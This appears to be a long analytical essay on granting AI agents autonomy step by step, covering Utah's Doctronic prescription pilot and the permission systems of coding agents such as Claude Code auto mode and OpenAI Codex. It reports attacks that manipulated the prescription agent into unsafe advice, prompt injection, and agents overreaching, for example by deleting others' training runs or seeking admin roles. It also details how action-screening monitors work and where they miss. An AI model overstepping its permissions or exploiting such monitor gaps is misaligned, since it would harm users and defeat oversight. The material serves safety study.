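Combining ratings from different activities can produce a reliable measure of a trainee's overall level. *There is no “too small” for frequent workplace-based assessment*, a study of trainee anaesthetists, estimated that 12 ratings would be reliable enough if four supervisors each rated the trainee on three different activities. Spreading 12 ratings over six activities would be better still, but the two ratings for each activity would be weak evidence about that activity. Among the 20 trainees in the analysis, ratings did not differ significantly between activities, which gives some support to the view that the ratings reflect general ability, though the sample is small.

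*It does not have to be either or!* reports that supervisors usually make everyday decisions about trust without extensive structured observation, and that they weigh qualities such as integrity and humility as well as skill at the task. A trainee who hides mistakes is dangerous in every activity. The closest human precedent for task-specific permission therefore includes a judgment, even if an informal one, about the person's general dispositions.

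How the scheme is run also matters. In *Learning Analytics of a National Entrustable Professional Activities Platform*, trainees whose programmes held committee reviews less often had 59% lower odds of reaching the expected level. The study can't show that less frequent reviews caused the difference, but they could plausibly hold back a competent trainee.

Patil and colleagues apply the idea to AI in medical education, with levels based on how much damage an unreviewed error would do. AI formats and summarises material at the lowest permitted level and helps people make judgments about students at the highest. They exclude autonomous grading and admissions decisions. They also point out that an AI system, unlike a trainee, doesn't learn from a supervisor's corrections, isn't accountable for the results, and may get worse without warning when its developer updates the model.

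Scarce evidence is one of the main problems with entrustable professional activities (EPAs) in medical training, but it should be less severe for agents where good records exist. A medical school has to wait for suitable patients and available supervisors, whereas a subscription company can run its agent overnight on every old account closure in its files.

### Recording permission by task

An organisation that tests each kind of decision needs a record of which ones the agent may make. In 2026 several groups proposed formats for such a record, which differ in what an agent must show before it gets more freedom.

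*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* calls a team's written case for using an agent the Agency Justification Record, and gives it six criteria:

- nobody can fix the steps of the task in advance
- the information is unstructured
- the work involves acting in other systems
- people can tell whether the agent is making progress
- the team can contain the risk
- the agent offers a measurable advantage over the existing method

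For the last criterion, the team must choose a threshold beforehand so it can't invent a justification afterwards. In the paper's example, an agent coordinating hospital discharges would have to cut delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. A proposed agent for reviewing code fails four of the six criteria, so the team uses a simpler AI tool.

This evidence can justify having an agent, but a 20% cut in delays does little to show which actions are safe without approval. A companion document, the Agentic Delegation Policy, sets those permissions by sorting actions into three tiers. The discharge agent may read charts and compare medication lists alone, must get a clinician's approval for discharge instructions, and may never sign discharge orders. The policy requires new tests when the model changes, but the paper sets no standard of evidence for letting the agent do alone what once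 needed approval. Two senior practitioners helped to shape the documents, and nobody has yet tried them on real systems. Buyers may struggle to fill them in from developers' published results. The paper cites an index of 30 deployed agents, 25 of which had no disclosed internal safety evaluations.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) requires more evidence before an agent gets more autonomy. Its Agent Capability and Authorization Profile is a record for one agent in one workflow, so the same agent can have different permissions in another. An organisation using the profile lists which actions the agent may take freely, which it may take only under certain conditions and which it must never take. The organisation then assigns a risk level and uses it to set "promotion gates", the results the agent must achieve before it gets more authority.

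To pass a gate, the agent must meet the organisation's thresholds in repeated tests, including unusual cases with serious consequences. The tests should cover both safety and task performance, and may compare the agent with people. The results count only for the version tested. Live monitoring must also show stable behaviour, and the people accountable for the agent must sign off the change. The World Economic Forum regards standard model benchmarks as insufficient on their own because they often miss problems such as misused tools. But it lets each organisation set every threshold, so two companies could follow the playbook and set very different standards. It calls the profile an early contribution and reports no trial of it.

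A scheme for cybersecurity teams divides permission more finely. For each workflow, the team decides separately how freely the agent may read data, change it, send messages, spend money or delete things. Deletion covers any change the agent cannot undo without a saved copy, which would include closing an account if that destroys its records. In one example, an analyst at first approves every decision to cut a suspicious computer off from the network. Three months of accurate decisions would justify letting the agent act alone on up to five workstations at a time, if the evidence of an attack is strong. Two false alarms in three months would be grounds for restoring the approvals. These numbers are invented, and there is no reported trial of this scheme either.

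Making an agent's actions reversible may be an easier way to widen its autonomy than improving the agent. The subscription company could suspend accounts for 30 days before deleting anything. If that cut the loss per wrong closure from $40,000 to $200, the limit on the error rate would rise from 0.01% to 2%, and the agent that gets 0.5% of closures wrong would qualify to suspend accounts unsupervised.

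*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives a formula for deciding when to promote an agent to more autonomy. A person reviews the agent's work on one skill in batches and records the share that needs correcting. The agent becomes eligible for promotion when this correction rate is below a fixed limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the organisation has a reliable automatic measure of quality, the agent must pass that too. A person must then authorise the promotion, but demotion is automatic if the correction rate rises too far. Because the rate has to fall, an agent that needed no corrections from the start could never become eligible.

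A low correction rate may also mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention, so Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting known errors to check. The results would also give the company an estimate of d for the cost rule. If clerks caught half of the planted errors, a correction rate of 3% would imply the agent was wrong about 6% of the time, which is still within the 10% limit for refunds. Weber and Taneja's small pilot used an AI judge to score the quality of an agent's answers before and after it received an expert's methods. It did not test whether the promotion formula identifies skills that an agent can safely use unsupervised.

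## How Utah granted an AI permission to renew prescriptions in stages

In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI agent renew prescriptions, under a plan that relaxes physicians' supervision in three phases. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026) called it the first US pilot in which an AI prescribes without a doctor's oversight. That description fits the later phases better than the first, in which a physician approves every renewal.

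The agent belongs to Doctronic, a company that offers free AI health advice and $39 video visits with physicians. The law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, so Doctronic needed an exemption. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend a rule for one company for a limited time if the regulator responsible for that rule agrees. The office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025. The agreement covers one product doing one task and sets no requirement for the underlying model's scores on general benchmarks.

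### What the agent may do

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the signed version despite its title, describes each step of a renewal. The patient verifies their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent matches the name and the drug, then looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a physician.

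The agent asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests that were due. It then applies clinical guidelines and either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the request to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point. Medical Economics (2026) reported that each renewal costs $4 and that patients whose requests the agent does not approve get a free video visit.

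The agent may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, and it may renew only drugs on an agreed list. The original list has 192 drugs in nine classes. They range from vitamin E to apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding. Wrongly renewing apixaban could do far more harm than wrongly renewing a vitamin, even though both decisions are prescription renewals.

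### Which 250 renewals

In phase 1 of the signed agreement, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. Unsupervised action begins in phase 2, when the agent sends renewals for the next 1,000 patients immediately and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase 3, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, and there are also quarterly checks of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

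Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with the agent, but its agreement with the state sets no minimum rate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy promises in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that pilots leave the supervised stage "on evidence, not on schedule", but a set number of patients with no minimum agreement rate looks more like a schedule. The office must approve the move to phase 2, so it could refuse if the results were poor, but outsiders can't tell how poor they would have to be.

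Medical Economics reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a JAMA Health Forum article, described a review of the first 250 patients overall. The signed agreement supports the overall count. The state has since amended the agreement so that each medication group advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group. Doctronic may have planned to follow this stricter rule before its contract required it.

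The amendment makes the test much more task-specific. Suppose patients requested all 192 drugs equally often. Five of them belong to the class that prevents clots, so only six or seven of the first 250 renewals would be for those drugs. The original rule would then have let the agent renew them unsupervised almost entirely because it had done well with other medicines. The agent now needs 250 filled prescriptions for drugs in that class first. Even if all 250 renewals were faultless, an error rate of 1% would still be quite possible.

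The stricter rule also takes much longer to satisfy. Doctronic received 2,317 requests between January and September. If those requests were spread evenly over the list, it would take about three years to receive 250 for clot-preventing drugs, and a pilot can last three years at most. Demand is uneven, so common drugs will reach 250 sooner, but some groups may never leave phase 1. Medical schools have the same trouble collecting enough observations of each activity.

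The state's published explanation does not define the medication groups. If they are the nine classes on the original list, some are very broad. The class for inflammation and pain contains both cetirizine, a hay fever tablet, and prednisone, a steroid with serious long-term side effects. In that case, an agent could qualify to renew prednisone after a series of good decisions about cetirizine.

### Evidence from a different task

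Doctronic's main evidence before the launch was a study of 500 remote urgent-care consultations. The company's two founders co-authored the study. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the physician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of them.

When an urgent-care patient has a new complaint, such as a sore throat, the AI has to diagnose it. In a renewal, a physician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the AI has to check whether anything has changed since then that makes the drug unsafe or useless. An AI could be very good at diagnosing sore throats and still fail to detect that a patient's kidneys are getting worse.

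The state later made a similar point in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published in May. It noted that urgent-care clinicians can observe the patient, which partly makes up for missing records. A patient's history matters most in long-term illness, and neither a prescription record nor one conversation with an AI reliably captures that history.

Officials had earlier been less careful to distinguish urgent care from renewals. According to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), the Department of Commerce said that Doctronic's data showed its AI's prescription recommendations matched physicians' in more than 99% of cases. That figure appears to come from urgent care. Using it as evidence about renewals assumes that ability at one medical task carries over to another, which is a smaller version of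 the argument for relying on general capability scores. When physicians reviewed real renewals, they agreed with 91% of the agent's recommendations. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but the 91% figure comes from the task Utah was authorizing.

Some critics also wanted broader evidence. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts said that AI prescribers should meet rigorous standards like those for doctors. Doctors spend years in training and pass broad examinations before they are licensed to prescribe. Utah asked Doctronic for a safety plan and had several medical professionals review it, but did not require a comparable examination.

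Ordinary renewals also reveal little about how the agent responds to manipulation. In March, Axios reported, security researchers tricked the system behind the refill service into spreading vaccine conspiracy theories, tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. The researchers said flaws remained after they told Doctronic about them. The state acknowledged possible weaknesses under hostile use in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It also noted that hard limits prevent the agent from dispensing controlled substances. This is a reasonable reply about methamphetamine but less reassuring about drugs the agent is allowed to renew, because its own questions and rules are the main protection once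 physicians stop approving each renewal.

### Results under supervision

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of cases.

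The agent recommended renewal for about 72 of every 100 requests. The first physician agreed with about 66 of those, the second accepted another four, and neither accepted the remaining two.

Doctronic has publicly used the 97% figure, but it is biased in the agent's favor because a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the agent. A second physician would probably have doubted some of the 66 approvals too. The 91% figure doesn't have this bias, though it may partly reflect differences between physicians. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, agreement can't show whether the agent is better or worse than a typical physician. Finding that out would require knowing which renewals were right, for example by following what happened to the patients.

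A more serious limitation is that the physicians judged each case on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent never learned that a patient had developed kidney disease, the reviewer might not know either, and both could reach the same wrong answer. The physicians also worked for Doctronic. Some of the disagreements look mild, since Doctronic's early analyses rated their risk as none, minor or minor-to-moderate.

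Physicians judged 69% of the agent's clinical escalations correct and the other 31% overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That could spare patients needless delays, but it would also change the agent during the test, and physicians' agreement with the more cautious version would be weaker evidence about the new one. Utah's agreement with Doctronic does not require the company to restart phase 1 after such a change.

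Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) recounts later figures from data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Of 2,317 requests from January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier 72% unless the two figures count different things. Many patients may have failed the identity check, asked for a drug that was not on the list or given up, and the 72% may cover only the cases in which the agent reached a decision.

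The reviewers flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, and both physicians disagreed with the AI on each one. If they reviewed about 600, that is roughly 2%, which fits the earlier results. A flag does not mean anyone was harmed, and Doctronic reports no adverse events. But in phase 2, renewals like these would reach the pharmacy before any physician saw them.

The Associated Press reported in July that Doctronic expected to begin fully automated renewals soon. Seven months after the pilot began, Fierce Healthcare still placed it in phase 1. If only the renewals the AI completed count towards the amended rule, at most two medication groups can have reached 250 by the end of September. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which covers the pilots the state added in October, describes the amended rule but doesn't mention any promotion. The published results therefore seem to come entirely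 from supervised use. They are evidence about whether the agent should start acting alone, but not about how well it performs when it does.

The original term ended in October 2026, and any continuation required a new decision by the state. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in mid-November.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* found in March that there were no plans for independent evaluation after the launch. The state had begun one by the summer. According to Nonalgorithmic, 10 volunteer clinicians were doing the evaluation in October, and there was no official auditor. The state says it verifies key figures instead of accepting them from companies, but for most of the pilot's first year the published agreement rates came from Doctronic's own staff.

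### Changing the rules drug by drug

In its May memorandum, the state proposed new conditions for particular drugs after members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards had raised concerns about them:

- **Flecainide**, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, should come off the list.
- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which prevent clots, should require questions before each renewal about bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, newly started drugs such as aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" should send the case to a physician. The first renewal should last 30 days, with a physician visit at about day 90 and physician reviews twice a year after that. Current laboratory results should be on file before the agent renews anything.
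- **Corticosteroids**, such as prednisone, should have separate rules for short and long use. The agent should never renew a short course of decreasing doses by itself. Patients taking prednisone long term should see a physician at day 60 and every three months afterwards.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a diuretic for high blood pressure, should require a blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal, and a physician visit at day 90.

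The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug. It also mentions clearer procedures for certain drugs in its slides for the medical board, but its public list of contract changes does not include the conditions for clot-preventing drugs, corticosteroids or chlorthalidone.

The proposals came from clinicians' knowledge of what a wrong renewal could do, not from a failed test. This knowledge was new information about L, the loss from an error in the previous section's cost rule, while the agent's error rate stayed the same. Setting limits this way was sensible because 250 renewals might include very few patients for whom a drug had become dangerous. An agent could have a perfect record on flecainide simply because it had not yet handled a difficult case.

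The proposals are uneven, however. The memorandum sets no conditions for ticagrelor, which also prevents clots, or for other diuretics, including furosemide, though all of these are on the original list. The state may have concentrated on the drugs that board members happened to name. A rule for each class would have left fewer gaps, but it would also have put even low-dose aspirin under the same restrictions as apixaban.

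### The dispute over missing records

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They insisted that medical professionals must review such proposals before they take effect, according to the letter as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*. The board's head, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that members had learned of the pilot from the news.

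The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They saw no need to suspend a programme in which physicians still approved every renewal, and said they could change or cancel it if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also invited the board to examine the results with them, and the two sides later set up a joint working group.

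This was a good answer about phase 1, but it did not address the objection to later phases. The American College of Physicians acknowledged the phase 1 reviews but objected to the eventual aim of issuing renewals without a physician's prior approval. It argued that a refill request may be a chance to notice that an illness is getting worse. Smith made a similar point from experience, telling the Associated Press that patients' histories have often changed when they come back after six months.

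A critic quoted in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) wanted the state to suspend the pilot and redesign it to protect patients and produce usable long-term information. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a publication of the consumer group Public Citizen, argued that medical boards, not commerce departments, should make these decisions.

The most specific criticism appeared in JAMA Internal Medicine in August. Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found nothing in the public materials to show that the system had access to patients' laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. For example, a rule that sends patients with failing kidneys to a physician won't work if the agent has no information about their kidney function. The agent asks about recent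 tests, but a patient may not remember a result or understand why it matters.

The state had considered this problem in a May memorandum that compared three options. The first would forbid a renewal unless Doctronic had retrieved the patient's health record or the patient had agreed to a free remote appointment. The second would require Doctronic to recommend one of these steps and record why patients declined. The third would leave the rules unchanged. The office recommended the second. It feared that the first would exclude the people who most needed the service, and cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

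The office also argued that ordinary renewals often rely on limited information. Clinicians may approve refill requests from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own records. Requiring a full health record from Doctronic would therefore hold it to a higher standard than some of the alternatives. People who cannot get a renewal may also stop taking a drug they need. The memorandum cites an estimate that links 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking medicines as prescribed.

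The comparison with ordinary practice is fair, since a slow and careless process isn't safe just because a human runs it. But the office had no measured error rate for ordinary renewals, and the agreement sets up no comparison group to measure one. The pharmacist's emergency refill is also a weak precedent, because it covers a short gap, while Doctronic's agent may renew a drug for 90 days and then renew it again.

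The office also argued that the list already left out drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum calls for laboratory results before the agent renews apixaban, and for a blood test for chlorthalidone. Nonalgorithmic adds that levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, are also on the list and need blood tests to be used safely. The critics have the better argument for these drugs. For vitamins and hay fever tablets, a missing laboratory result hardly matters, and requiring a full record would mostly keep patients waiting.

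Critics also asked who would be responsible for a wrong renewal. Every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, and patients keep the right to sue. But under the agreement, the licensing division will not take action against a physician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled. Doctronic's terms stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and in May the state proposed that the company delete that clause. But Jaiswal and colleagues reported in August that the terms capped damages and denied any physician–patient relationship.

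### Stricter terms for later pilots

By October 2026 Utah had authorised several more medical AI pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed Legion Health, Nolla Health and August AI alongside Doctronic, and reported that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) also described a pilot in physical therapy after childbirth, run by the company Expect Fitness.

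Legion Health and August AI renew existing prescriptions, as Doctronic does. The approved lists for these pilots range from about 20 drugs to about 200. A shorter list makes it easier to collect enough evidence about each drug, but the service helps fewer patients.

Nolla Health's agent has a harder job than Doctronic's, because it diagnoses acne and issues first prescriptions. Lund (2026) reported in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* that the agent would also start in three stages. The state limits it to low-risk treatments applied to the skin. It must refuse or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. The office says it demands more evidence when the possible harm is greater, and Nolla's terms are stricter than Doctronic's at almost every stage.

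| | Doctronic's signed agreement | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Before prescriptions go out | A physician reviews every renewal | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| Condition for less supervision | 250 patients, later 250 prescriptions per group; no stated agreement rate | At least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops over hundreds of cases |
| Second stage | Physicians review every renewal afterwards | Physicians review prescriptions weekly afterwards |
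| Third stage | Monthly review of 5–10% | Monthly review of at least 10% |

If a severe adverse event occurs in the Nolla pilot, regulators must be told within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. This resembles the automatic demotion that Weber and Taneja recommend. Doctronic's signed agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time but does not provide for an automatic return to full review. The state also plans for approved outside evaluators to check the clinical and technical evidence for new proposals, which should help it rely less on companies' own figures.

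The 95% threshold is better than none, but how strict it is depends on how the state counts disagreements between physicians. Doctronic's early results would fail at 91% if only the first reviewer's judgment counted, but pass at 97% if approval from either reviewer were enough.

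## The case for checking each action, as coding agents do

Utah's pilots give an agent more freedom as it builds a record on one kind of prescription. Companies that make coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer, instead check each action just before it takes effect. They ask whether anyone could reverse it, what it might destroy and whether it reaches outside the user's own environment. On this view, a mediocre agent can safely read a file, but even an agent with an excellent record shouldn't delete a customer database unasked.

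Checking each action covers tasks that nobody thought to test. It also guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them instead of the user's. A competence test offers little protection against this, since an agent under an attacker's control may be as skilful as it was when tested.

Capable agents also overreach without any attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that an automatic check stopped at the company. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed other people's training runs. In another, an employee wanted read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control. Neither mistake seems to come from a lack of general ability.

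### How users widened autonomy themselves

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, by default it asked users for approval before most actions that edited files, ran commands or used the network. Users could turn these requests off, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often they did. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

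Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses instead that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Many interruptions had little to do with safety. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may take on harder work, which needs more correction. And interrupting an agent can't undo an irreversible action it has already taken.

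Anthropic also infers a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, whereas better models alone should have caused a jump at each release. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

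The inference is plausible for some work but doesn't follow from these figures. Smooth growth suggests that something besides new models lengthened the turns, but that could be misplaced trust as easily as deserved trust. A fast agent could finish one of METR's five-hour tasks in 40 minutes and have no unused ability left. Anthropic warns against comparing METR's figure directly with the length of turns. The figures from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence because success and independence rose together, although Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. For an overhang to matter for safety, agents with more freedom would have to do no more damage, and the study doesn't measure harm.

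Another of the study's findings more strongly supports checking actions. Of nearly a million actions that Anthropic sampled from other companies' software running on Claude, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that is right, a check that caught only those would let more than 99% of actions proceed without interruption. However, Claude classified the actions, and it could not reliably tell real ones from simulated ones.

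### Approval fatigue

An agent can ask a person to approve each action, but people who answer many prompts stop reading them. In March 2026 Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Most prompts were probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the work plans Claude showed them. Although some of those rejections will have been about taste rather than danger, they suggest that people read plans.

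Users also removed prompts. About half of command-line Claude Code users had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. Many of the rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which allows it to do almost anything.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly found that the most common kind of prompt, a raw one-line command, gives the user the least information.

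Checking more diligently is hardly practical at scale. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

Approval fatigue is also a problem for anyone who wants to widen an agent's permissions based on its record. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline, and that developers of these tools shouldn't assume it means users want to stop being asked. Weber and Taneja's planted errors would help detect approvals given for these reasons.

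### How auto mode screens an action

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a check by a second AI model. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the default is no longer limited to certain plans and now applies to interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor in recent versions.

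Actions that only read or search run immediately. Edits inside the project folder do too, because developers keep earlier versions of their code and can undo a bad change. Most other actions go to the second model, called the classifier, which allows or blocks them. It first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then a slower check on only the actions it has flagged.

By default the classifier blocks many actions, including mass deletion in cloud storage, transfers of sensitive data to outside services and changes to live systems. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project). The agent prepared to delete the copies on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. The classifier is supposed to block that deletion because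 the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic withholds these so that neither the agent's explanations nor an attacker's hidden text can cause the classifier to make a bad decision. A separate filter scans incoming material for prompt injection and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

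When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users can also write fixed rules that always force a prompt or a refusal. They can state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", but Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that this limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. Fixed rules also give users more direct control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, criticises commercial agents for often making users choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer they can barely control.

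The actions that auto mode allows are still unsupervised, because no person has approved them. Evidence of competence is now needed for the classifier rather than the agent. The classifier makes one kind of decision, whether an action should run, and Anthropic's studies of auto mode are in effect task-specific tests of its competence. Permission still depends partly on the agent, since auto mode works only with Anthropic's more recent models.

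### The classifier compared with people

For its main experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command.

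The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier caught 137 of the 143 that the testers stopped, so adding the testers to it would have stopped only six more, and 110 would still have got through. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Under the cost rule for unsupervised action, a catch rate as low as the testers' makes most human reviews hard to justify.

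The gap is too large for chance to explain, but the testers weren't working on their own code, and developers whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. Still, real users approve 97% of prompts. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which should have made them easier for both the classifier and the people to catch. Anthropic didn't report the false alarm rate for this experiment, and the catch rate means little without it, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands.

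Anthropic had reported both rates in March for an earlier version of the classifier. On 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about 40. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The slower second look had cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an outside benchmark in which automated permission systems also missed some overreaching actions when the requests were deliberately ambiguous.

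The other comparison used sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that allowed Anthropic to use their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

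These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which could explain the whole difference. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total but about 2,600 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally dangerous. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been more careful or doing safer work. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

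Outside firms tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the permission checks were bypassed, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

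Anthropic designed or commissioned all of these tests of its own product, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is easier to reconcile with the 13.6% figure if people review three important changes more carefully than they click through 300 prompts. Anthropic acknowledged in March that for someone who carefully approves every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression". Yet its testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer prompts probably wouldn't make people good reviewers unless they also knew what each action would do.

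### OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies first on a sandbox, a set of technical limits on which files and networks the agent can reach. Codex works freely inside the sandbox. In Auto-review mode, a second agent decides on requests to go outside it, considering the user's intentions and the likely effects. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the limits don't change. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but its auto mode doesn't require it.

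*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the arrangement with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted people under manual approval, but went to the reviewer instead, which refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

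In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached. Anthropic reported 83% in March, but on real cases, so we can't tell from these figures which product is better. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving some commands, and warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

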